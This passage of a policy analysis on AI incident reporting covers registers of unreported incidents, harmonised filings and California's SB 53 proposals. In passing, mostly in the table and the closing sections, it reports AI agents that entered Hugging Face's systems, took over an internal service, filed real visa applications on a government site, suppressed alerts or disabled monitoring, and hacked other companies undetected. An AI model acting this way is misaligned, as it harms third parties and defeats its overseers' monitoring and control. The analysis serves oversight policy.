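Like Article 33(5) of the GDPR, DORA requires organisations to record incidents they don't have to report. Its duty covers all of a financial firm's ICT-related incidents, whether or not they are major. A similar duty for AI developers would put on record decisions that officials can't otherwise see. If a developer reported nothing for a year, an inspector could still read how it had handled its unreported incidents.

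Such a record might also help the developer. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders knew that agents in an evaluation were exchanging messages, but the leaders who handled the service takeover in early July did not. An entry in a register of AI incidents, with a named person responsible for reading it, would have given those leaders a place to look. It would have taken little effort, though it might not have helped, since people ignore registers too.

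Each entry should contain four dates: the first alert, the first time a person looked at it, the confirmation of what happened and the classification decision. It should also record who made the decision and why. GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. This would let an investigator check the entries against the original logs. The brief also recommends more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent. These would have helped Hugging Face, which could see an AI agent in its network but couldn't tell whose it was.

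Lawyers would probably dislike the duty most, because a register of unreported incidents would help anyone who wants to sue. Schwarcz and colleagues found that American lawyers already go to some lengths to prevent such documents from being written. If the law required entries, lawyers would make them short and bland. That loss would be tolerable, because even a bland entry would show that the company knew something on 27 June. The Irish Commission fined Twitter partly because the company lacked such a record, which suggests why the dates matter.

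Volume is a more practical difficulty. A developer's automated monitors may raise thousands of alerts a day, and a duty to write up each one would produce a register that nobody could use. The duty could instead begin when a person escalates an alert to the safety, security or legal team. A developer might then discourage escalation, so an inspector would have to sample the alerts that were not escalated.

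### One filing for several authorities

From January 2027, a single critical safety incident could require reports to Cal OES, New York's new office and two Illinois agencies. If it also met the European definition, the EU AI Office would be a fifth recipient. The White House may add another recipient. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted forms to a live government website, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Hoefer writes that a presidential task force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents, and put Emil Michael, a Defense official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

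Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how an American utility may have to report one cyber incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials gave "a lot of attention" to fitting CIRCIA's final rule into existing requirements.

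The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a working model of single-point reporting. It takes one report and forwards it to the right agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency for pollution or the Federal Railroad Administration for a train accident. In Europe, the Digital Omnibus would create one portal for reports under NIS2, DORA and the GDPR.

A common form for the three state AI laws would be fairly easy to design, because they share a definition and ask for nearly the same facts. A developer covered by all three might well send the same document to each state within 72 hours. California's 15-day limit would then lose much of its practical effect, even without an amendment.

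But authorities want reports for different reasons. AT&T's stolen call records were clearly a matter for a privacy regulator, yet the SEC's staff thought they did not belong under the mandatory heading for investors. A form that satisfies every authority tends to include every question that any of them wants answered, which makes it too long for an early notice. If authorities harmonise their definitions as well, they may settle on the narrowest. Khan notes that existing American and European rules on frontier AI have different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats, and considers harmonising them a substantial project in itself.

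A shared filing can also expose a company to more enforcement. CIRCIA generally stops other regulators from penalising a company using information they learn only from its report to CISA, but it makes an exception for a regulator that accepts that report in place of one it requires itself.

Even if done well, this remedy would shorten only R, which is rarely the problem. Once OpenAI understood the Hugging Face incident, it needed one day to classify and announce it. A single filing is still useful in the first hours, when the people who would otherwise fill in five forms are also trying to stop an agent.

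### What the current AI proposals would change

OpenAI opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This went further than OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation, which, as Khan points out, applied its reporting duty only to deployed models.

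The monitoring requirement is the more valuable half of the request because it would reduce D, the detection lag, while SB 53's reporting duty already covers models that are not on sale.

The request also defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table shows how this definition applies to four events from 2026, including three, listed first, in which nobody was hurt.

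| Event | SB 53 now | OpenAI's proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Not reportable, according to the state | Covered |
| OpenAI's agents take over one of its internal services | Probably not reportable | Not covered unless they could also have reached a third party's data |
| Anthropic's model, unable to load a practice form, files 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department site | Probably not reportable | Probably not covered, since it bypassed no security controls |
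| OpenAI's internal agents suppress alerts or disable monitoring | Reportable only if deceptive and if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Not covered, if no third party is involved |

OpenAI's definition would catch the incident that embarrassed it but miss the internal warning signs that came first.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports another objection, made by the company executive Darren Kimura, that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead because it can absorb costs that smaller competitors cannot. OpenAI has said that its own tighter controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The concern applies far more to monitoring and security than to reporting, which is cheap. Legislators could limit the costly duties to developers with over $500 million in revenue, as SB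 53 already does for safety frameworks, though a smaller company's model could be just as dangerous.

A month later, on 18 September, Governor Newsom made a broader request in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked state officials for advice on adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition, so that it would cover those that large developers had recently reported. Depending on the wording, this could cover all four events in the table. It would also provide the second, broader definition that a backstop clock needs.

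According to the order, some agents had worked undetected for months to hack other companies. But its request about incident reporting covers only what developers must report, not whether 15 days is the right limit, when the period should begin, or whether developers should record the incidents they decide not to report. The list of proposals that the Governor of California published on 18 November has the same gap. It includes expanded incident reporting and independent testing during training, but no change to the reporting deadline.

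A broader definition under the existing trigger would still let developers classify incidents slowly. It would also miss much of what happens with open models because, as Khan notes, a developer that has released a model's weights can't observe what the model does on other people's computers. Reports on those models would have to come from users or victims, who can already use California's portal but aren't required to.

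The proposals could become a bill soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If legislators write the new definition into the statute, they will need another statute to correct it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had advised the state to make its thresholds adaptable over time, including those for reporting adverse events. In New York, the Department of Financial Services might be able to use its rulemaking power to require records of unreported incidents without waiting for the legislature.
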